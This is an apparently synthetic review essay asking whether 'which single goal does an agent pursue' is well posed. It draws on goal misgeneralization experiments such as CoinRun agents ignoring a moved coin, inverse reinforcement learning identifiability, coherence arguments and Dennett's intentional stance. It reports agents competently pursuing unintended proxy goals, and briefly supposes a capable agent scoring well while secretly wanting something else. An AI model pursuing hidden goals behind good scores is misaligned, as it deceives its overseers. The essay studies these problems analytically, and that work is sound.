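# Whether asking which single goal an agent pursues is well posed

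## The question and what it takes for granted

Developers train a modern AI agent by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it until the scores are good. Several goals usually fit the same good scores, so the scores leave open which goal the agent is pursuing. Researchers therefore build situations in which the possible goals call for different actions, and watch what the agent does. They tend to report the result as a fact about the agent, for example that its goal in a video game is to reach the coin, or the right-hand end of the level. Such a report makes sense only if the agent has a goal, has only one, and keeps it across situations. Researchers disagree about how often all three conditions hold.

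### An experiment with pictures

A well-known model for such tests comes from image recognition, where the question was about cues rather than goals. Convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, learn to label photographs from large collections such as ImageNet. In an ordinary photograph, a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a correct label doesn't show which of the two the network relied on. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried to separate the two. The networks had much more trouble than people with silhouettes and edge drawings, which keep the shape and remove the texture. But networks often do badly on any picture that looks unlike their training photographs, so this result did little to show which cue they relied on.

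Their better idea was the cue-conflict image, which combines the shape of one object class with the surface texture of another. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make an image of a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a standard network, assigned 71.1% of its confidence to "tabby cat" for the original photograph. For the repainted cat, it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to a lemur and a black swan.

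The full set held 1,280 images, five for every pairing of a shape and a texture from 16 everyday categories. Eighty of them paired a category with itself (a bicycle in bicycle texture, say), so Geirhos and colleagues left those out of the analysis. They also used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people and the four networks then assigned one category to each image. The instructions told the people that there was no right or wrong answer. The score was a simple fraction:

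shape share = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither cue.

Geirhos and colleagues intended the score to measure a classifier's general reliance on shape or texture, not just its response to these particular pictures. They also showed that training changes this reliance. When they trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, its shape share rose from 22% to 81%. The test became the standard way to measure reliance on shape and texture, although Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that both its images and its ratio are unreliable.

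### The same idea with an agent

An agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function scores outcomes. The term can mean either the signal that trains the agent or a goal that an observer attributes to the agent afterwards, and the two are easy to confuse. A candidate goal is any goal that would explain the agent's behaviour in training. A conflict test is a situation in which cues or candidate goals that agreed in training call for different responses.

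The best-known conflict test for agents uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles and monsters. Only the coin gives reward. In every level, an agent trying to get the coin would therefore make the same run as one trying to reach the right-hand end.

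In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. Each level had a coin worth 10 points, always next to the right-hand wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

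A policy that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so the raw success rate can mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with their own agent, which collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that picked at random among rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's better record with monsters and pits could easily explain that small gap. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

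The ambiguity of the training levels seems to have caused most of the failures. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the failures became much rarer.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. An agent that acts incompetently in a new situation has lost a capability, and its behaviour is not evidence of a wrong goal. To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through the test environment. The "agent" explanation is that something pursuing a reward function produced the path. The "device" explanation is that a fixed rule with no goal produced it. Each explanation assigns the path a probability, averaged over all the reward functions or rules under consideration. Goal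 misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the training reward in the test environment, but the agent explanation still gives the observed paths the higher probability.

In a small grid world they could calculate both numbers. The probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.0674 for paths that imitated a policy with one memorised route, which failed as soon as its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge by eye whether behaviour looks goal-directed.

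In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a looser definition that covers any learning system. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if an observer can view the model as performing that task well. The model misgeneralizes if it has the capabilities that the intended goal needs, but its behaviour in the test fits some other goal and not the intended one. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and kept losing reward. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

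Shah and colleagues add two qualifications. Their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, and several goals may be consistent with what a model does in one setting. So even a clear case of goal misgeneralization need not be a case in which somebody has found *the* goal. It is enough that the intended goal fails to fit and that some other goal does. (The ambiguity itself now has a name: *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity, and shows in general terms that training under it may lead to goal misgeneralization.)

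### What a well-posed question needs

Mathematicians judge whether a problem is fit to solve by a standard that comes from Jacques Hadamard's work in the early twentieth century. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Well-posed problem* entry lists three conditions: a solution exists for any data, it is unique, and it is stable. Stability means that for any margin of error in the solution, however small, sufficiently small changes in the data keep the solution within that margin. A problem that fails any of the three conditions is ill-posed.

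*Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2009) explains that such failures are common in inverse problems. Predicting how a coin-seeking agent would move through a level is a direct problem, and inferring from its movements that it seeks coins is the corresponding inverse problem. The comparison with Hadamard's conditions is only an analogy, since there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two goals. Still, each condition has a counterpart among the assumptions behind "which goal does this agent pursue?"

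Here, the existence assumption is that the agent has a goal. The device explanation above allows for the possibility that it doesn't. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that networks do not directly encode goals. In the experiment behind this claim, researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is thin evidence about large agents, whose goals (if they have any) might show up in the network's activity even where the raw weights look uninformative. But it does force a choice between defining "having a goal" as a structure inside the network and defining it as a pattern in what the network does.

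Asking which single goal an agent pursues assumes that it has only one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that held twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. They describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". It is hard to say whether that is one goal or two.

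The question assumes that its answer is stable across contexts, so that a goal inferred from some situations carries over to others. This can be tested, at least on a small scale. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them with a second target object in a later stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, fitted on three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.73% of the time. Training did not reward this consistency, so the result is evidence for stable preferences. However, the contexts differed only in the maze layout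 and in which two objects were present.

A question that fails the stability condition may still be worth asking. Park (2026), in *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory*, recounts how Hadamard himself and the physicist Pierre Duhem understood the mathematics of chaotic motion but dismissed it as physically meaningless, because initial differences too small to observe grew into large ones. The same mathematics became a branch of physics in the 1960s and 1970s. If slight changes of setting changed an agent's apparent goal, that would also be worth knowing.

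### Two further assumptions

For a question about goals to be well posed, the goal must also be specified finely enough to distinguish it from rival goals, and it must be clear which system has the goal. Hadamard's list does not separate out these two requirements.

CoinRun illustrates the problem of how finely to distinguish goals. An agent that runs past the coin might be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached that wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right". But another pair of competing goals can always be found, and no amount of observation in one environment can distinguish some of them. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, have long known this. In *Identifiability in inverse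 reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good.

More varied evidence helps identify an agent's goal. Cao and colleagues prove that, for agents whose choices include a particular mathematical form of randomness, observations from sufficiently different environments recover the reward up to a constant. Outside such idealised cases, the requirements are demanding. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists full observability, an agent that maximises its utility and generalises perfectly, and an experimenter who can design the environments.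 Some ambiguity may remain whatever the experiment, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that many similar attributions could predict equally well, with no fact about which is correct.

Sometimes an agent's behaviour falls between two candidate goals. One of Shah and colleagues' agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, so "prefer shields always" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" both fitted its training. In longer episodes, after the monsters were gone, it behaved somewhere between the two, so naming either one as its goal would misdescribe it.

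It can be unclear which system has the goal, even within a single agent. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. In the levels with the passable wall, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, while the actor continued through it. The coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin. Language models add more candidates, because a model can simulate many characters and a goal might belong to a character rather than to the model.

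### Where pictures and agents differ

The agent experiment most similar to the elephant-skinned cat is one in which Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. They then tested it with a red line, which matched the original goal in shape, and a yellow gem, which matched it in colour. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This figure resembles a classifier's shape share, but a classifier must resolve the conflict one way for each image because it gives only one label, whereas an agent acts over many steps and may pursue different goals at different moments. It can gather keys for a while and then turn to the chests, or pursue one thing when it is near and another when it is not. A score that records only where the agent ended up won't show this.

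Researchers take four broad positions on this question. The most direct is that a capable agent has one goal, which good enough tests can uncover. The second treats goals as descriptions that are justified when they predict behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) takes this approach and derives bounds on such predictions. The third, which draws on studies of a maze-solving network, is that an agent has several motivations and features of the situation determine which one guides it. The fourth, applied mostly to language models, is that the system has no goal of its own and any goals that appear belong to the characters it simulates.

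## The view that a capable agent has one goal to find

On the most direct view, a capable agent has a unified goal, one that accounts for its choices in all the contexts considered, and an observer with good enough tests can identify it. The goal doesn't have to be simple. An agent that wants money, chess victories and a tidy room has one goal in this sense if it trades them off at consistent rates, because a single scale then ranks every outcome. The claim is mainly about agents more capable than a CoinRun player, and much of the argument for it concerns what stronger training would produce.

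### Why inconsistent preferences cost money

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay $1 for the item it likes better. It starts with C and $10. It pays a trader $1 to swap C for B, another $1 to swap B for A, and another $1 to swap A for C. The agent now has C again and $7. Two more rounds leave it with $1.

Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that ranks outcomes on a single scale is safe from it. If u(X) is the number the agent assigns to X, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

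The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem extends the idea to gambles, or "lotteries". The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
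- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

The coherence argument combines the theorem with the money pump. Agents that break the axioms are liable to throw away things they value. Sufficiently capable agents won't do that, so they will maximise expected utility, and the utility function is the one goal to find. Defenders expect training to do the work, since strong optimisation should remove any mistake simple enough for a human to predict. (Any behaviour at all maximises *some* function, so the argument is only interesting if the function is simple enough to predict something.)

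The dollar example relies on an agent that doesn't think ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and that refusing one ends the trading. It can see that if it holds A, it will pay to swap A for C. Trading B for A would therefore leave it with C and $3 poorer, so it refuses. It makes only the first swap and ends up with B and $1 poorer, which it prefers to keeping C. More careful versions of the argument are meant to work even against agents that know every offer beforehand. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps constructs one for each of the four axioms.

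### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that no theorem supports the first step of the coherence argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about losses or exploitation. Other cited results do concern losses, but they either constrain only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete. Connecting the axioms to losses requires money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions about how the agent will act.

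Thornley mainly disputes Completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Although an agent offered X or Y has to do something, it can lack a preference without being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will switch to whichever one gains an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates Completeness, so no single utility function represents its preferences.

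This case has a money pump too. Suppose the agent could have the egg plus a dollar. It can pass that up for the album, since it has no preference between them. It can then swap the album for the egg without the dollar, since it has no preference against that either. It ends up with something strictly worse than an option it passed up.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make both moves. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy keeps the album. Thornley proves that the policy protects the agent against every money pump for Completeness without requiring it to act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

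Thornley's defence depends on the assumption about transitivity. If the agent with circular preferences followed the same policy, it would trade C for B and then refuse A, because it has already turned down C and prefers C to A. It would keep its money, but only by refusing a trade it wants. The defence therefore covers agents with gaps in their preferences, but not agents with circular preferences. It still weakens the coherence argument more than it first appears to, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume Completeness.

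On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *there are no coherence theorems* replied that refuting the coherence argument would take a more compelling case against Completeness, and against other possible arguments that agents that violate it lose out. Other readers thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They used the term for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to having some kind of consistency.

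Thornley has shown that an agent can avoid sure losses without having a single scale of value, so we can't infer that an agent has one utility function just because it is capable. This doesn't show that trained agents will have incomplete preferences. Training might produce complete preferences anyway, perhaps because they are easier to learn than a policy that depends on remembering which options the agent has turned down. Finding out whether larger models become more coherent requires measuring them.

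### One goal for unfamiliar tasks

In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) coined "wrapper-mind" for an agent whose abilities all serve a fixed goal that nothing it learns can change. nostalgebraist thinks such agents would be disastrous and that developers can probably avoid building them, partly because humans are not like this. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses at thirty, whereas a wrapper-mind would use all its adult abilities to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

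Thane Ruthenis replies in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* that training pushes agents towards this structure anyway. Ruthenis accepts that simple heuristics often work better than explicit pursuit of a goal, because they are fast. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic well without wanting anything. But suppose that training covers a huge variety of environments, including ones unlike any the agent has met. Heuristics and local goals only approximate the training reward, and in some environment following them will no longer earn high reward. Only an agent that aims at the reward itself does well everywhere. Any other goal will eventually distract the agent from the reward, so training will gradually remove such goals.

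Ruthenis doesn't expect real training to reach this end point. The agent would pursue some approximation of the reward, and its development might stop halfway, as Ruthenis thinks it did in humans.

*Value Formation*, a longer essay by Ruthenis, describes how the change might happen inside an agent. At first the agent has many heuristics, each of which recommends an action based on one part of the agent's picture of the world. Training then adds a general search ability, which can look for ways to reach any given outcome. Training can't simply point this ability at the reward, because much of what the agent knows is stored in the heuristics in a form the search can't use, and removing them would make the agent worse. So the search's problems come from the heuristics at first, and the search gradually identifies what each heuristic is for.

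In one of Ruthenis's examples, a person camping in a forest becomes alert at a crunching noise without knowing why. On reflection, they realise that the reaction protects them from ambush. They can then look for other ways to avoid ambush, such as watching for movement in tall grass, and can teach the lesson to a child. They then generalise from "avoid ambush" and similar goals to a broader one, like "stay alive", and repeat the process until one goal covers everything.

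Ruthenis gives several reasons for the process to continue that far. An agent with conflicting goals can accept a series of bets that leaves it worse off, which is the coherence argument again. Running through a long list of goals before each action is slow. And a general goal still gives guidance where none of the old rules apply.

Even someone sympathetic to this view can doubt how widely it applies. *Value systematization*, an essay on a closely related process, points out that people try hard to make their moral values systematic but rarely do the same for their taste in food. It adds that AIs may systematise their values much less than humans do.

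### Why would local goals give way?

A more basic objection came up in the discussion under Ruthenis's post. An agent might notice that all its local goals share a theme and still not care about that theme. Animals eat, flee from predators and look after their young, and all of this tends to spread their genes. An animal that learned it could clone itself would care a great deal if its goal were to spread its genes, but would carry on as before if its goals were food, safety and its offspring. There are also many ways to combine several goals into one. The parts of the agent that favour different goals would have to agree on one of those ways, and if they couldn't, they could keep the goals separate.

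Ruthenis answered with the example of an agent that has trained on thousands of games and can win new ones. In each new game it has to work out a local goal, and that goal is reliably a good guide to winning. A memorised list of goals can't explain this, since the game is new, so something in the agent must represent what the local goals have in common.

The critic offered another explanation, in which any local goal can use general problem-solving as a tool and no permanent goal needs to direct it. In a game where everyone has a gun and wears red or blue, the agent recognises features it has met before and tries shooting at the other team. If the rules are very strange (say, the winner is whoever stands still for thirty seconds), a general desire to win won't reveal them either, so the agent has to try things and see what happens. Another commenter added that a network would save space by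 learning to produce goals like "win this game of Go" directly, without also storing the reward they serve.

Part of the disagreement is about how agents learn. Take the case of a boat-racing agent that has come to like steering in loops. Training strengthens its problem-solving only when that helps it win races, so Ruthenis expects the ability to develop tied to the goal of winning. The critic replied that better problem-solving helps with any goal, including steering in loops, and that an agent with memory can practise within an episode without changing its weights. Ruthenis accepted that this was a crux. If agents can quickly learn to improve in this way at things that training doesn't reward, there is no strong pressure towards a single goal.

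Neither side had much direct evidence. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, gave the standard argument that consistent decision-making seems to imply wrapper-minds. TurnTrout, who defends shard theory, asked why anyone should expect trained networks to have one goal active in every context when, as far as TurnTrout could tell, nobody had ever observed such a network. Brown and Young's maze agents did have fairly stable preferences, but they never faced the pressure Ruthenis describes, which comes from having to handle very different tasks.

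A third commenter, interstice, suggested that both sides might be right about different things. A mature civilisation of many minds that bargain with each other might behave, as a whole, like one mind with one goal, although no member has that goal. Similarly, a planet's path can be computed step by step from Newton's laws or as the whole path that minimises a quantity called action. If agents are like this, a test could find a unified goal that describes an agent's choices well, even though that goal appears nowhere inside the agent.

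Ruthenis's argument also leaves open which goal the agent would have. As the critic pointed out, a capable agent could understand what training rewards and score just as well while wanting something else entirely, for as long as scoring well suited it. So even if training does produce agents with one goal, someone still has to find out what it is.

### Finding the goal by choosing the environments

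*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the best mathematical support for thinking that an observer can find an agent's goal. It distinguishes two reasons why behaviour fails to reveal a reward function.

One harmless reason that different reward functions can fit the same behaviour is that adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes what the agent should do. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states express the same goal in different units. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward function so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. They also set aside the reward function that is equal everywhere, which fits any behaviour.

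The other reason is that a particular environment may not force the agent to reveal its preferences. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is worth something too, and the agent goes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. An observer can distinguish these possibilities by moving the walls, but not by watching the same maze for longer. If the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the observer learns that y matters and roughly how much compared with x.

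Each observation rules out some reward functions. If K(E, π) is the set of reward functions for which policy π is optimal in environment E, then after n environments the candidates are

K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ … ∩ K(Eₙ, πₙ).

An observer who can choose the environments can narrow this set quickly. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose how the agent's actions move it among a fixed set of d states can find every state's rescaled reward to within ε, using a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε).

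The procedure has two stages. In the first, the observer pairs the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or move to the other. The agent values the state it chooses at least as much as the other. One experiment can test many pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, as in a knockout tournament. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in a state and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. Suppose the state's true value is 0.7. The agent stays when offered an even chance of the best state, so the value is at least 0.5. It gambles when offered a three-in-four chance, so the value is at most 0.75. Each further gamble halves the range, and one experiment can do this for all states at once. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the two tournaments take about 10 experiments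 each and the gambles take 7, or about 27 in all.

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an observer could control an environment so completely, so they also study one who must choose from a limited set of environments. They show that picking the most informative environment each time is close to the best possible strategy. Their simulations used mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many settings they tried left an error of more than 5 on at least one square. Choosing further mazes let them identify the rewards much more effectively.

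This is a good argument for conflict tests. Moving the coin in CoinRun, or letting the agent pass through the end wall, is an informal version of moving the walls in the maze. The argument also helps explain why a single test so often leaves several candidate goals possible.

But the proof assumes much of what is in dispute. The agent must behave optimally in every environment and have the same reward function in all of them. The main result also lets the observer see the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never reaches. Amin and Singh show how to find an agent's goal if it has a single fixed one, but they don't show that an agent has one.

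Comparing an agent's choices across environments could provide a warning that it doesn't have a single goal. If those choices rule out every reward function except a constant one, then no single goal makes them all optimal. The agent may still have one goal and sometimes make mistakes, but allowing for mistakes creates a problem that more environments can't solve.

### Three readings of one policy

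Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is. They describe the agent with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and must infer both R and p from it.

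Take an agent that can either take a coin or leave it, and suppose that it takes the coin. At least three readings fit.

| Reading | Reward for taking | Reward for leaving | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of R | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the higher reward | Takes the coin |
| Minimiser of −R | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lower reward | Takes the coin |
| Fixed rule, no reward | 0 | 0 | Takes the coin whatever the rewards are | Takes the coin |

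The same construction works for any number of situations. R gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The agent could then be maximising R, minimising −R, or acting without any reward. Even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every possible situation could not choose between these readings. Amin and Singh's procedure would return R for all three, because it assumes the agent is a maximiser.

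Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second and third readings, strange as they seem. They measure the complexity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every reading that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. But all three readings in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so all are close to the minimum complexity. Turning any reading into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, so a simplicity rule can't distinguish what an agent wants from what it most wants to avoid.

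They also argue that the reading most people would consider right is probably more complex than these, because a sensible account of human preferences has to record people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples, whereas the result about simplicity is proved, assuming a "reasonable" programming language. A contrived language could make any chosen reading short.

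Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more ordinary example than the minimiser of −R. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is a sensible way to pursue either one.

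### What restores an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about the agent's goals or rationality that can't be inferred from its behaviour. They call these normative assumptions.

Researchers usually assume that the agent is roughly rational. In many inverse reinforcement learning methods, the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's expected long-run reward. Such an agent makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often than minor ones. This assumption rules out the minimiser and the fixed rule, so observing the agent in varied environments can then narrow down its goal, as Amin and Singh describe. The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic, because an agent that makes the same mistake every time looks as if it wanted the result. Researchers can partly deal with this by allowing for particular biases,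 such as short-sighted planning, and estimating them along with the goal. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of "agent" and "device" explanations needs a similar assumption, because it requires a probability for each path under each reward function.

Another option is to look inside the agent. If Alice's decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she is after the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half, she is after Bob. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a trained network has no labels. Researchers can sometimes interpret part of a network because they know how training used it. With CoinRun's critic, for example, a higher number means a better prospect. But the critic and the actor had learned different stand-ins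 for the coin, so knowing how to read the critic was not enough to determine what the whole agent was after.

How much the choice of reading matters depends on how the reading will be used. All three readings in the table predict that the agent will take the coin, so someone who only wants to forecast its next move can use any of them. Someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, or to give its goal to a more capable system, has to choose among them, and confusing R with −R would be about the worst possible mistake.

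## The view that a goal is a description that predicts behaviour

On the second view, an agent has a goal to the extent that treating it as having that goal predicts its behaviour. Several accounts of what an agent wants can give the same prediction. This view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Researchers have since turned the idea into formulas for scoring an agent's behaviour.

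### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, which became a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*, describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance works from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the system works as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance has four steps:

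1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. Usually these are the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, in the light of what it believes.

The prediction is often only partial. A chess position may allow many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. An observer who assumes the player wants to win usually can't predict the exact move, but can dismiss most of the legal moves as unlikely.

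The stance includes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed is unavoidable, because its first step assumes rationality. Someone who uses the stance won't describe a strong chess player as someone who wants to lose but keeps choosing the wrong moves.

One objection to this test is that everything seems to pass it and so count as having a goal. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

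But then whether something has goals seems to depend on how much the observer knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict people's behaviour from physics alone. They would no more need to talk about people's goals than an engineer needs to talk about a thermostat's. Dennett thinks these Martians would still miss something. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move on the telephone dial. If that is all they see, they don't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it predicts behaviour well is an objective matter.

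### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a more exact test, based on data compression. It counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data point by point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. One example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to make five black bars, but random errors have changed some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer, as long as the exceptions are few enough.

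A goal can serve as the rule, with the agent's mistakes as the exceptions, and this can make prediction far easier. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule, and in principle it can contain a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognises the chess player can predict what the grid will do by looking for a good move, instead of calculating the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps.

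By this standard, the same data can easily contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella differently and bet on what she will do. Their interpretations mostly agree, and both do much better than chance. Occasionally they disagree about something serious, as when Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if Brown is right, that doesn't settle which interpretation is better. Jones can count the case as one of the errors any such scheme will make, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett concludes that both patterns could be real, with no deeper fact about which of them gives Ella's true beliefs.

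This conclusion holds only if there is no pattern in *when* each of them wins. If Brown did better on weekdays and Jones at weekends, a third interpretation that switched between the two would beat both. Some interpretations also fail because their defenders need ever stranger stories to explain the misses. In *True Believers*, Dennett calls the problem of equally good rivals practically negligible for human beings, the most complex intentional systems we know. An agent in a small maze gives an observer much less evidence, so ties should be more common there.

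### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation that compares "agent" and "device" explanations. Langosco and colleagues later adopted this comparison. In this comparison, a device follows a rule that maps its most recent observations and actions to its next action, and an agent pursues its goal with some rate of error.

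Each explanation averages over its possible rules or goals, with more weight on those that seemed more plausible beforehand. Orseau and colleagues call this weighted average a mixture. If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = M_agent(path) / (M_agent(path) + M_device(path)),

where M_agent(path) and M_device(path) are the probabilities that the two mixtures assign to the observed path.

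Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contained one goal for each balloon. The device mixture covered rules that depend on what is directly in front of the system and on its last move. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules, not counting random variation. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

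| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

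The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means that the agent mixture made the path about 940 times as probable as the device mixture did. The slow trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the difficulty of reaching the balloon outweighed the detours.

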